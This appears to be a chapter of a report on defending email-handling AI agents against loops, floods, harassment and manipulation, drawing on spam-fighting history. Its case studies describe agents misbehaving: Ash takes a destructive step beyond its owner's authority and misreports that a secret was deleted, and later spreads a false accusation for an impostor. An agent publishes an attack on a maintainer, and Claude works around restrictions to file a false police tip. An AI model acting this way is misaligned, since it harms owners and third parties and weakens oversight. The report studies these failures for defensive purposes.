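One careful participant can end a loop between two agents. If the first agent answers a fraction *a* of the messages it gets and the second answers a fraction *b*, a message to the first leads to an average of (1 + *a*)/(1 − *ab*) messages, including the original. If the first agent answers everything and the second answers half, the average is four. Owners can therefore protect themselves from loops even if some other owners take no precautions.

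Group conversations are more dangerous. Suppose five agents share an email thread and each replies to everyone for 30% of the messages it receives. Every message reaches four other agents, so *r* is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the conversation tends to grow even though each agent ignores most messages. If they reply to 20% instead, *r* falls to 0.8 and the expected total is five messages.

### Email's rules for automatic replies

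Email programs had this problem long before language models, mostly because of out-of-office notices. The IETF standard *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834; Moore, 2004) calls the worst version "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message causes several more and each of those sets off the same fault. It gives several rules that keep *r* low.

An automatic reply should carry the header field "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied", a technical line that readers don't normally see. Other programs shouldn't answer mail marked this way. The reply can also have an empty return address (a null return path). Automatic replies normally go to the return address, and a program must not send one if that address is empty. To limit the damage if both precautions fail, a program shouldn't send the same out-of-office notice to the same person more than once in several days,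 and the recommended default is seven days. Each reply should also go to only one recipient, which prevents the growth in the five-agent example.

Language-model agents can break all of these rules without anyone intending it. An agent that sends mail through an ordinary account may well leave out the marking and use a normal return address, so its replies look like a person's. It may also not see the marking on mail it receives. The Gmail configuration from OpenClaw Lab gives the model the sender, subject, a short extract and the body of each email, but not the Auto-Submitted field. Ada uses a language model to recognise automatic mail, which helps when senders leave out the marking, but ordinary software can check the field first at almost no cost.

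The null return path doesn't prevent loops if the agent replies to the address in the From line, as a person would. The seven-day limit on repeating a notice doesn't help either, because a model words every reply differently. Applying the limit to all replies would stop the loop but make the agent useless for negotiating with a haulier, since a negotiation can take six emails in an afternoon. Moore's standard waives the seven-day limit for services whose users expect an automatic answer. If such a service asks for replies to go to another automatic program, it must prevent loops, but the operator has to choose the method.

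A stranger could also start a loop by sending one agent an email that appears to come from another. Checking DMARC before replying would catch many of these forgeries. The standard's advice not to send long replies to unverified addresses is sensible for agents too, since it keeps them from flooding someone who never wrote to them.

### Budgets, stop conditions and cheap triage

An owner who doesn't charge senders can still limit how much strangers cost them, most simply by capping the agent's daily fees. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, caught his agent wasting $1,000 in tokens over a weekend. A cap would have stopped the agent even if he hadn't noticed.

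The program that runs the model should enforce the cap, because the model may not follow an instruction to be thrifty. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that checks four things before each call: the size of the input, how fast it is growing, the number of further calls and the total spent. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed. They also examined 95 public software packages that connect agents to tools. Only 17 had a safeguard against such attacks, and only one of those limited cost, so an owner shouldn't assume that a limit exists by default.

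Shortening old conversations also saves money, but deleting them can make agents fail. On 12 tasks that required earlier information, agents with a compressed history succeeded 10 times with one model provider and 11 times with another. With the history deleted, they succeeded only twice with each provider. Keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%.

A flood can use up a single cap early in the day and leave the agent unable to answer anyone, so the freight company should keep a separate budget for hauliers it already knows. Limits per sender help against loops but are weaker against crowds, so unknown senders also need a shared limit. Fiu's first 4,000 emails came from 1,600 senders, an average of 2.5 each, so a limit of five emails per sender would have let most of those people through.

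Reply loops need a limit on the length of the exchange as well as its speed. OpenClaw's loop guard suspends a pair of bots for 60 seconds if they exchange more than 20 messages in a minute, according to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*. Two agents could stay within that limit and still exchange 28,800 messages a day. Ash and Flux averaged fewer than 300 tokens an hour, so they would probably never have triggered the guard, which also doesn't cover email. For groups of agents that share one incoming message, OpenClaw has a stricter rule that ends the discussion after four rounds or 32 turns. An email agent could similarly stop after, say, eight replies in a thread until a person approves more.

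A separate OpenClaw feature detects repeated tool calls, but its main part is off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, it blocks a call after 20 repetitions with identical results and normally counts only within one run. An email loop starts a new run with each message, so the count would restart every time. Background jobs need their own expiry dates because they can continue after the conversation that created them ends.

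Cheap triage reduces the cost of the messages that remain. Ordinary software can first set aside automatic replies and oversized attachments, and a small model can then sort the rest. Suppose sorting costs a fifth of a cent per email and 95% of a flood is junk. Sorting 100,000 emails would cost $200, and passing the remaining 5,000 to the main model at five cents each would cost $250. The total would be $450, compared with $5,000 for sending every email to the main model. Irarrázaval warns that smaller models follow instructions less reliably, so the sorting model should only be able to choose a category, with no tools or access to private files. It will sometimes classify a real haulier's email as junk, so it makes sense to keep junk for a few days before deleting it.

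## Harassment of agents and by agents

Some people who pester an agent want its owner's money or secrets, but others want to wear it down or are curious about what it will do under pressure. Agents can also wear people down, because an agent can use the address where it receives messages to write to strangers.

Harassment is unwanted contact that is repeated or that singles someone out. It can occur even if the sender intends no harm, which matters with agents because it is often unclear whether anyone intended an agent's actions. Forty emails in a week to the same professor come close to harassment, even if each is polite, and so does a single long attack on a named volunteer, but one sales email to a shop isn't harassment.

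### Concessions that were never enough

In case study 7 of the field study by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash made the mistake of naming six researchers without their consent in a published account of its first week of emailing people. One of the six, Alex, complained in a public Discord channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove Alex's name or the whole list.

Either would have been a reasonable remedy, but Alex rejected both and kept asking for more. Ash handed over the full document, then deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory. When Alex asked to see the memory file, Ash refused to show all of it but offered a record of what it had removed. Alex then demanded that it delete the entire file. Ash first offered to, but then called the demand disproportionate, so Alex accused it of lying again. Alex told Ash to leave the server. Ash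 agreed, and began refusing requests from users who were not involved in the quarrel.

Ash also contradicted itself, which gave Alex more to complain about. Ash had said that the record of Alex was gone, but another researcher, Adam, noticed that it had admitted in a private conversation to knowing who Alex was. The names were no longer in Ash's files, but the conversation about them was still in its context. Ash explained this correctly, but by then this sounded like an excuse.

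Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and each time it then replied to the next person who addressed it. It had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, so it could only announce that it would stop. Shapira and colleagues point out that even an agent with perfect judgement would have failed here without a mute function.

Ash held out on one point. Alex offered to forgive it if it deleted its entire memory file, and Ash refused, even after another agent argued that losing one's memory isn't the same as dying. Ash had spent over an hour promising to leave when its owner, Chris, stepped in and ended the episode. Chris told Ash that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. If Chris had been asleep, Alex could have gone on for much longer.

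Shapira and colleagues attribute Ash's behaviour to training that rewards helpfulness and sensitivity to distress. Ash treated Alex's continued unhappiness as a reason to make further concessions. The agents Doug and Mira had recognised the false story about Andy's stolen accounts as a trick, but Ash had no false story to detect because Alex's complaint was true. An owner could deal with this by deciding beforehand what the agent may offer people it has wronged, such as a correction and a way to reach the owner.

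### A mailbox disabled to keep a secret

Persistence can do damage even when nobody is unpleasant. In case study 1, Natalie asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie then asked Ash to delete the email containing the password.

Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Natalie kept pressing, and Ash eventually suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, then confirmed when Ash asked her to, and Ash went ahead without checking with Chris.

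The reset erased the email setup on Ash's machine, so Ash could no longer use its mail. Ash had reported that the secret was gone, but it was still on the mail provider's website, where Chris could read it. Chris wrote "You broke my toy" and had to reinstall everything by hand. The next day he asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it, and Ash published an account on Moltbook in which it declared that nuclear options work. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing Natalie's credentials.

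Ash could have asked Natalie to change her password. Shapira and colleagues say Ash lacked the common sense to see that its owner used the mail system it was about to disable.

### Who bears the harm

The owner is usually harmed first. Chris lost a working mail system in one case and nearly lost his agent's services in the other. Other users can also suffer, as they did when Ash stopped helping anyone. If a haulier with a grievance persuaded the freight company's agent to stop doing its job, the other hauliers would have no way to report their late loads.

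Vile messages from strangers can also harm the people who read an agent's logs. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said that the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. An employee who checks a freight agent's mail will see disturbing material far less often, but the owner should still expect some and avoid having one person read all the mail.

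Philosophers and AI companies disagree about whether abuse can harm the model itself. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or matter morally for other reasons, and that companies should prepare for it. In August 2025, partly because of this concern, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end abusive conversations in its chat app. Its announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a subset of conversations* (2025), reports that Opus 4 showed apparent distress in tests with users who kept asking for harmful material, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain about Claude's moral status and presented the feature as an easy precaution.

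The main objection is that a model trained on human writing will produce distressed language wherever a person would, whether or not it feels anything. Shapira and colleagues cite research in which models' measured "anxiety" rose after they read traumatic stories and fell after they read meditation exercises, but make no claim about inner experience. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, went further in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025). He wrote that today's models show no evidence of consciousness, and that treating them as possibly conscious is dangerous because it encourages delusions about them.

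An owner can let an agent end an abusive exchange without first settling whether the agent can suffer. The owner gives up little by adding this feature, and it would have helped Chris whether or not Ash could suffer. The decision is harder when protecting the model would require the owner to give up something, such as a useful address.

Anthropic has given Claude a limited ability to end chats. Claude is supposed to use it only as a last resort, after attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to, and not when someone may be in danger. The user can start a new chat immediately. An agent with an email address would need something stronger, because the same person can send another email. The program around the model could offer a tool that mutes one sender for a day and notifies the owner. The mute should affect only that sender, so that an angry stranger can't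 get the agent to ignore everyone else.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the proposal. Willison (2026), writing on 12 February, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which responded to the closure with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh.

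The post was about 1,100 words long. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that it accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code only because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome. Shambaugh explains the real reasons in his blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the work for its volunteers. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to do it himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making.

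Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he read online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. These comments are not a representative sample, but they suggest that the post persuaded some people. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and apologised.

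Shambaugh considers himself unusually well prepared for the attack. He knew its author was an agent, so he didn't have to fear that an obsessed person might come after him. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and he had time to publish a reply the same day. Someone who learned of such a post from a prospective employer would be in a much worse position.

People also harassed the agent. According to a reader who commented on the blog, they filled its GitHub pages with prompt injections and a string of text that makes Claude refuse to continue.

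### The search for the agent's operator

Shambaugh could easily write to the agent, but not to the person responsible for it. Nobody claimed MJ Rathbun for days, while it kept submitting code and blogging. Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. The third instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how he also collected the account's public activity, using instructions from a reader. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't show whose software it was.

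The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. According to The Shamblog, the operator called the agent a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Isolation and separate accounts are sensible security measures, but here they also made the operator very hard to trace.

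The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, reply to comments and blog frequently, and mostly left it alone. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. After the attack drew criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, but didn't explain why the agent kept running for another six days. The agent published an apology but left the attack online.

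The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Parts of it read as if a person wrote them and others as if a model did, and the agent could edit the file, so it isn't certain who wrote which lines.

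Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The first explanation fits the agent's long posts, which appeared faster than a person could have researched them, and its style, which differed from the operator's. However, the operator is anonymous, could have invented the whole account, and released no full logs. Shambaugh made his estimates carefully, but he was the target of the attack, and no one else has much better evidence.

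The answer makes little difference to Shambaugh, whose reputation suffered either way, but it matters more to other agent owners. If the first explanation is right, someone who wished him no harm caused the attack by giving an agent a combative personality, a blog and almost no supervision. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive.

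### How a stranger can aim an agent at someone else

A stranger can also use somebody else's agent to harass a third person. In case study 11, which Shapira and colleagues ran after the two-week study, Natalie posed as Chris by copying his display name in a new private channel. She told the agent Ash that a man named Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. She instructed it to warn all its email contacts and ask other agents to write about him on Moltbook.

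Ash sent the warning to its full mailing list and beyond. Within minutes, other researchers were asking Natalie about the urgent message, and some complained about spam. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account there was temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason. The accusation harmed no real person, because the name in it is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther. Ash didn't notice the joke, and would presumably have accused someone with an ordinary name just as quickly.

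An email from Ash would have been more convincing than one from an anonymous accuser. It came from an address the recipients had dealt with before, and it could pass every sender check because Ash did send it. The person accused could trace it to Ash, and perhaps to Chris, but would have no easy way to find Natalie. Natalie also had to write only one message, while Ash supplied the list of recipients.

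This kind of abuse can also happen without an impostor. A man who wants to bother his former wife could give her number to a dozen delivery agents and ask each to call her about a parcel. She would get twelve calls, each reasonable on its own and made by an agent with no reason to think she was unwilling. No agent would see the pattern, and a rule against calling the same person twice wouldn't help because each agent would call only once.

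Agents do refuse some requests like this. In case study 13, Natalie asked an agent to send her an email that appeared to come from another of her accounts. The agent recognised this as forging a sender's address and refused, even when she said it was a harmless exercise. But Ash didn't need to forge anything in case study 11. A useful rule for owners is that a stranger's request isn't enough reason for an agent to contact someone new. If a haulier asks the freight company's agent to notify a warehouse, the agent can check that the warehouse is part of the delivery.

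### Gratitude that nobody asked for

The best-known unwanted email from an agent was a six-paragraph thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, praising his life's work. It was sent on Christmas Day 2025 by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 in AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives agents computers and open-ended goals. The agents' goal that week was to perform random acts of kindness. Pike responded publicly and furiously, using several obscenities.

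Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the project's records. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It sent the note about six minutes later, having spent much of that time working out which buttons to press in Gmail. It had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created other programming languages, and it then began looking for a fourth recipient.

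Pike's note was one of hundreds that the agents emailed before van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov, complained, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). The agents then began writing guidance about kindness with consent. In an earlier two-week period, several of them had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or made-up information, but many people never received them because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

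Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, told Willison that the project had now instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and probably should have done so sooner. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. That may be true of each email, which takes seconds to delete, but Pike was angry about a machine imitating gratitude, so the lost time wasn't the main harm.

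### Agents looking for paid work

By September 2026, agents were writing to strangers to try to earn money. The first detailed report, Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) by the journalist Ernie Smith, described agents from a platform called iLands. One of them, using the name Leo Ashford, told Smith that his website's error page repeated a myth, then offered to work for him as a researcher. Others offered similar work for about $25. The agents were trying to earn enough to pay for their own tokens, and Smith, a freelancer, noted that they were competing for his job.

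Smith reports half a dozen emails in two days in the introduction, and over a dozen in three days in the main text. In a separate post that day, Smith (2026) counted four in the previous three hours. These figures could all be true of different periods, but they don't give a reliable rate. An agent on iLands also noticed the discrepancy. In *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, it confirmed the story, criticised the numbers and offered readers its fact-checking services.

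Jeff Sebo, one of the philosophers who argued for taking AI welfare seriously, received even more. He told 404 Media that he had counted roughly 40 emails from iLands agents in a week (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Nearly all began by mentioning his research on AI consciousness and welfare. Some only asked him questions, but most requested a donation or paid work. Another agent asked a tabletop gaming news site to advertise its adventure about a singing mushroom hill (Codega, 2026, *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*).

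Many of these emails were polite and specific. One to the software company DB Pro accurately described the company's competitors, disclosed that the sender was an AI, and promised not to follow up. But if 40 agents each email Sebo only once, he still gets 40 emails. So limiting each agent to one message per person isn't enough, and the platform has to count all the messages its agents send to the same person.

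iLands' founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found no instruction from the platform or human coordination behind the emails. If so, the agents chose the same man because they had similar goals and searched the same web. Famous people and experts on AI will probably get far more of this mail than others. iLands added an unsubscribe link and said that it was considering rate limits and ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

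Relevant emails can take more effort to deal with than obvious spam, which a moderator can reject immediately. In *AI slops from Eve*, Solar Designer (2026) describes a morning when an "automated security researcher" called Eve submitted several messages to a mailing list he moderates about open-source security. He reluctantly approved three because he couldn't rule out that they had some value.

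The security expert Bruce Schneier also received two emails from agents about security, and published both. Schneier (2026) describes them as "vaguely coherent" in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and it reported which website defences had stopped it. The second had surveyed 257 sign-up forms and found that eight contained instructions meant to catch bots. Two emails aren't harassment, and Schneier's readers may have found them interesting, but his experience would be different if every agent with an observation about security wrote to him.

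### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Some public addresses are meant for messages that people have to take seriously. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions by Claude on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

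The tip ended up in spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. But the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If a company that develops the model and studies its failures can miss such a message for two months, an ordinary owner may well never find out.

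### What agents owe the people they contact

An agent that contacts people should say it is an AI. Most of the agents in these cases did, including those that wrote to Pike and Schneier, so disclosure alone doesn't prevent annoyance. But it helps people decide how much time to spend on a message and how worried to be. Shambaugh was less frightened because he knew he wasn't dealing with an obsessed human.

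The first agent that wrote to Schneier complained that honesty brings no benefit, since websites block bots whether or not they identify themselves. This is a fair point about incentives. Websites could respond by giving declared agents a separate form or address, which would also keep their messages apart from other mail. But the lack of benefit doesn't justify an agent in hiding what it is, because the recipient would then have to find out.

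The agent should also name someone responsible for it. Neither of the agents that wrote to Schneier did. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes getting an email from an iLands agent called Christopher and wondering who would take responsibility for the exchange if he answered. Naming only the model isn't enough, and can mislead people. AI Village signed its emails "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people who blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project.

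Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable, their owners traceable and those owners liable. A strict version would expose people who run harmless agents and have good reasons not to publish their names. As a compromise, each agent could give a working contact address that a person reads, while its platform or mail provider keeps a record of the owner's identity in case of serious complaints. This would work fairly well for iLands, which runs its agents' accounts, but would be harder to enforce against someone who runs OpenClaw at home and opens accounts under false names.

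Finally, an agent should stop contacting anyone who asks it to. Anti-spam law already requires this for commercial email in many countries. The request should cover every agent run by the same owner, and a platform should let people refuse all its agents at once, as iLands' unsubscribe link now does. Ordinary software should keep a list of these requests and check it before every message, because an agent may not remember a request from an earlier conversation. Willison notes that an agent with control of a whole computer still needs instructions as well, since it could otherwise open a new email account elsewhere.

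Willison would go further and leave every decision to contact a stranger to a human. That seems right for thank-you notes and sales pitches, since nothing is lost if they wait for approval. It would be too strict for the freight company's agent, which may need to ask an unfamiliar warehouse whether load 4471 has arrived. The owner could approve such enquiries in advance and require a person's approval for anything else.

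People can also harass an agent by telling it to stop, as when Alex told Ash to leave the server. Whether the agent should comply depends on whom the request affects. Anyone should be able to stop an agent from writing to them, without giving a reason. But Ash's departure would have affected everyone else who used it, so that decision belonged to Chris.

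## What email spam taught about open addresses

Many of the defences an agent's owner can use against unwanted strangers began as defences against email spam. Some suit agents better than they suited people, but others depend on the recipient getting annoyed, which a model doesn't do.

Engineers designed email on a small network of universities, companies and government laboratories whose users mostly trusted each other. The basic mail protocol of 1982 lets any server deliver a message to any other without prior arrangement, and the sender pays nothing per message. Email could therefore spread worldwide without anyone needing permission to join, but advertisers could also reach millions of people for almost nothing.

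### How 28 sales could pay for 350 million emails

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that advertising by post costs between $250 and $1,000 per thousand letters, or at least $250,000 per million. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 to send a million emails. At that price, a spam campaign can cover its costs at a response rate that would leave a postal advertiser with a large loss.

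To measure the response rate, the researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). They ran eight of the intermediate machines that passed Storm's orders to these computers, and changed the orders so that the links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. On the copy of an online pharmacy, they counted each visit to the purchase page as a sale and took no money.

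Over 26 days, Storm's computers sent almost 350 million of these pharmacy emails. People visited the site from about 10,500 internet addresses, and 28 of them tried to buy something, nearly always a male-enhancement product. Their purchases would have totaled $2,731.88.

A spam campaign makes money when the chance that an email leads to a sale, multiplied by the profit on a sale, exceeds the cost of sending the email. For the Storm botnet, that chance was one in 12.5 million. An advertiser who kept half of each $100 sale would have earned $4 per million emails, a twentieth of what a spammer for hire charged. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's operators were selling the advertised drugs themselves and sending the spam at the expense of the people whose computers they had hijacked. They estimate that the whole network could have brought in about $3.5 million a year, but warn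 against generalizing from one botnet to all spam.

An attacker who writes to agents can use the same formula, with a successful attack in place of a sale. If he gains $100 from each success and pays $80 per million emails, he breaks even with one success in 1.25 million emails. If tailored emails cost him a cent each, he needs one in 10,000. Fiu, the agent in the hackmyclaw challenge, resisted 6,000 emails, but this record is compatible with attacks succeeding as often as once in 2,000 emails, so an agent can look secure in a public test and still be worth attacking.

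Spam costs its recipients far more than it earns. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. The working-paper version (Reiley and Rao, 2012) estimates that society loses $100 for every $1 of a spammer's profit, about three times the ratio for car theft. The true ratio is probably higher, since the $20 billion covers only the United States and the $200 million is revenue, not profit.

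For agents, the imbalance could be worse. Having models read the pharmacy emails that produced $2,731.88 in sales would have cost $17.5 million, at the five cents that each of Fiu's early emails cost.

### Filters and blocklists

A content filter classifies an email by its text. Many filters use Bayesian statistics, based on how often each word appears in mail that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a drug's name appears in 1% of spam but only 0.01% of legitimate mail. An email that contains the name then has about a 99% chance of being spam (0.01/(0.01 + 0.0001)). The filter combines many such clues into one score.

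Kanich and colleagues sent the Storm botnet's spam to test accounts at Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail, and found that all three services' filters were very good at keeping it out of the inbox. Spammers had already responded to filters by varying the wording of every message and sending more messages, but most of the variations still advertised the same few products.

These filters protect an agent much less well than a person, because they learn from what annoys people. The email about a restructuring meeting that OpenAI reproduced was polite, relevant and free of drug names. If its words are equally common in spam and legitimate mail, the Bayesian calculation leaves the probability of spam at its starting value of 50%. Yet an email that a person might find dull could lead a model to send an employee's address to a stranger. Filters can also remove automatic mail that a person would barely miss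 but an agent needs, such as the confirmation of an account it has just opened. An owner should keep the spam filter because it removes ordinary junk with little effort, but shouldn't count on it to detect manipulation.

A blocklist lists the internet addresses of machines that have sent spam, regardless of what the messages say. Many are caught by sending to spam traps, which are mailboxes that exist only to attract spam. Of the roughly 41,000 Storm computers that Kanich and colleagues observed, 81% appeared on one such list, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders. Half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. Once a computer was listed, most mail domains accepted less of its spam, although many small domains seemed to have no effective protection.

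Blocklists work because a spammer has to send so many emails that some reach a spam trap. Someone who writes three careful emails to one freight company's agent will probably never reach one. If he uses a free Gmail account, his emails come from Google's servers, which the company can't block without also blocking many of its customers.

Reputation systems extend the idea from machines to senders, and they fail when creating a new identity is free. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2004), in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication*, consider a recipient who accepts only one email from each unknown sender. A spammer can defeat this rule by creating a new identity for every email. Blocking all unknown senders would stop the spammer, but then nobody could use email to make first contact, which is one of its main purposes.

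This problem is worse now that agents can open their own mailboxes. A bad reputation deters only senders who would lose something by abandoning their address. The freight company can reasonably trust a haulier's address after two years of accurate delivery dates, but it learns almost nothing from the clean record of an address that someone created this morning.

### Making senders try again

Greylisting reduces spam by answering an unfamiliar mail server's first delivery attempt with a temporary error and a request to try again later. Ordinary mail servers retry automatically, but much spam software moves on to the next address. *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012) explains that volume matters more to spammers than reliability. *More on Greylisting still works* (2010) reports that, in one measurement, about two thirds of unfamiliar sending addresses never successfully retried,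 even though greylisting was already well known.

Five years later, Pagani, De Astis and colleagues ran real spam software against a greylisting server for *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*. Greylisting stopped every message from programs responsible for over 43% of the world's spam. It failed against another major family, Kelihos, which waited at least 300 seconds, the default delay in popular greylisting software, before retrying. Kelihos was stopped by nolisting, in which a domain lists a primary mail server that doesn't answer and a secondary one that does. None of the programs they tested got past both defenses.

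Greylisting costs an agent's owner almost nothing, since no model runs until the email gets through. But in the university records that Pagani and colleagues examined, only half of the greylisted messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50 minutes. An agent waiting for a sign-up code that expires in ten minutes would often receive it too late. Greylisting also won't stop an attacker who uses an ordinary mail provider, because the provider's servers will resend the message.

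A challenge-response system holds an email from an unknown address and sends back a link to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. If the sender solves it, the system delivers the email and approves the address for future emails.

Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2011), in *Measurement and Evaluation of a Real World Deployment of a Challenge-Response Spam Filter*, studied this kind of filter at 47 companies for up to six months. It kept out nearly all spam, and 94% of the mail in users' inboxes came from approved senders and arrived without delay. But people solved only about 151,000 (3.5%) of the 4.3 million challenges it sent.

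Most of the other challenges were responses to spam with forged sender addresses. More than a third went to addresses that didn't exist, and up to 45% may have reached people who had never written to the company. Occasionally one of these people solved the puzzle, which delivered the spam. Challenges also landed in spam traps. Most of the companies' servers avoided blocklists throughout a test of more than four months, but one was on at least one blocklist for 129 days.

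An agent could avoid many of the misdirected challenges by sending them only when an email passes DMARC, the check that its visible domain is genuine. However, a CAPTCHA is a poor test for an agent's correspondents. Today's models can solve many of these puzzles, so the test may admit a hostile agent and reject a courier company's automatic notice because nobody is there to solve the puzzle. Isacenkova and Balzarotti also point out that challenges can't stop someone who targets a particular person, because he can solve the puzzle himself. This would add only about ten seconds of work for a stranger who has spent an afternoon inventing a story for the freight company's agent.

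### Making senders pay with computing time

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to perform a computation for each email. The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. The sender's computer builds a short text from the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, then runs it through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that looks random. It keeps changing the number until the result begins with a required number of zeros. This takes many attempts, but the recipient can check the result by running the function once. Because the text includes the address and time, the sender can't reuse the work for other recipients.

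The puzzle has to be hard enough to stop spammers without stopping everyone else. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated the difficulty in two ways. In the first, spammers buy their own computers for about $1 a day each, including electricity and internet access, and can charge a tenth of a cent per email. The puzzle must limit each computer to 2,000 emails a day to make spamming only marginally profitable. In the second, spammers control a million hijacked computers, and the limit must be 250 emails a day per computer to reduce spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail.

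| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Emails per computer per hour | 83 | 11 |
| Legitimate senders who would exceed the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The last row comes from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The average computer sent about 60 emails a day that would need a puzzle, but some businesses sent far more, and many people sent all their mail at once, soon after turning on their computers. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a puzzle on every email would block too many honest senders. According to a post on CircleID, a site about internet policy, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable. Adam Back wrote in 2004 that he was using Hashcash to help legitimate mail get past filters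 instead of requiring it from everyone.

An agent's owner could require the puzzle only from strangers, which would spare regular correspondents. But computing time is cheap compared with running a model. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of $1 a day for computing, a 346-second puzzle costs the sender about 0.4 cents, less than a tenth of the five cents that Fiu's owner paid to process an email. To match the five cents, the puzzle would have to take 72 minutes. An honest haulier would telephone rather than wait that long, and a criminal would solve the puzzle on a hijacked computer.

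### Refundable deposits

Loder and colleagues propose a payment that honest senders get back. An unknown sender deposits a small sum, which they call an attention bond, with a third party before the email is delivered. The recipient chooses the amount and can keep the money after opening the email. If she does nothing, it returns to the sender after a set period. She can also approve the sender so that future emails need no deposit.

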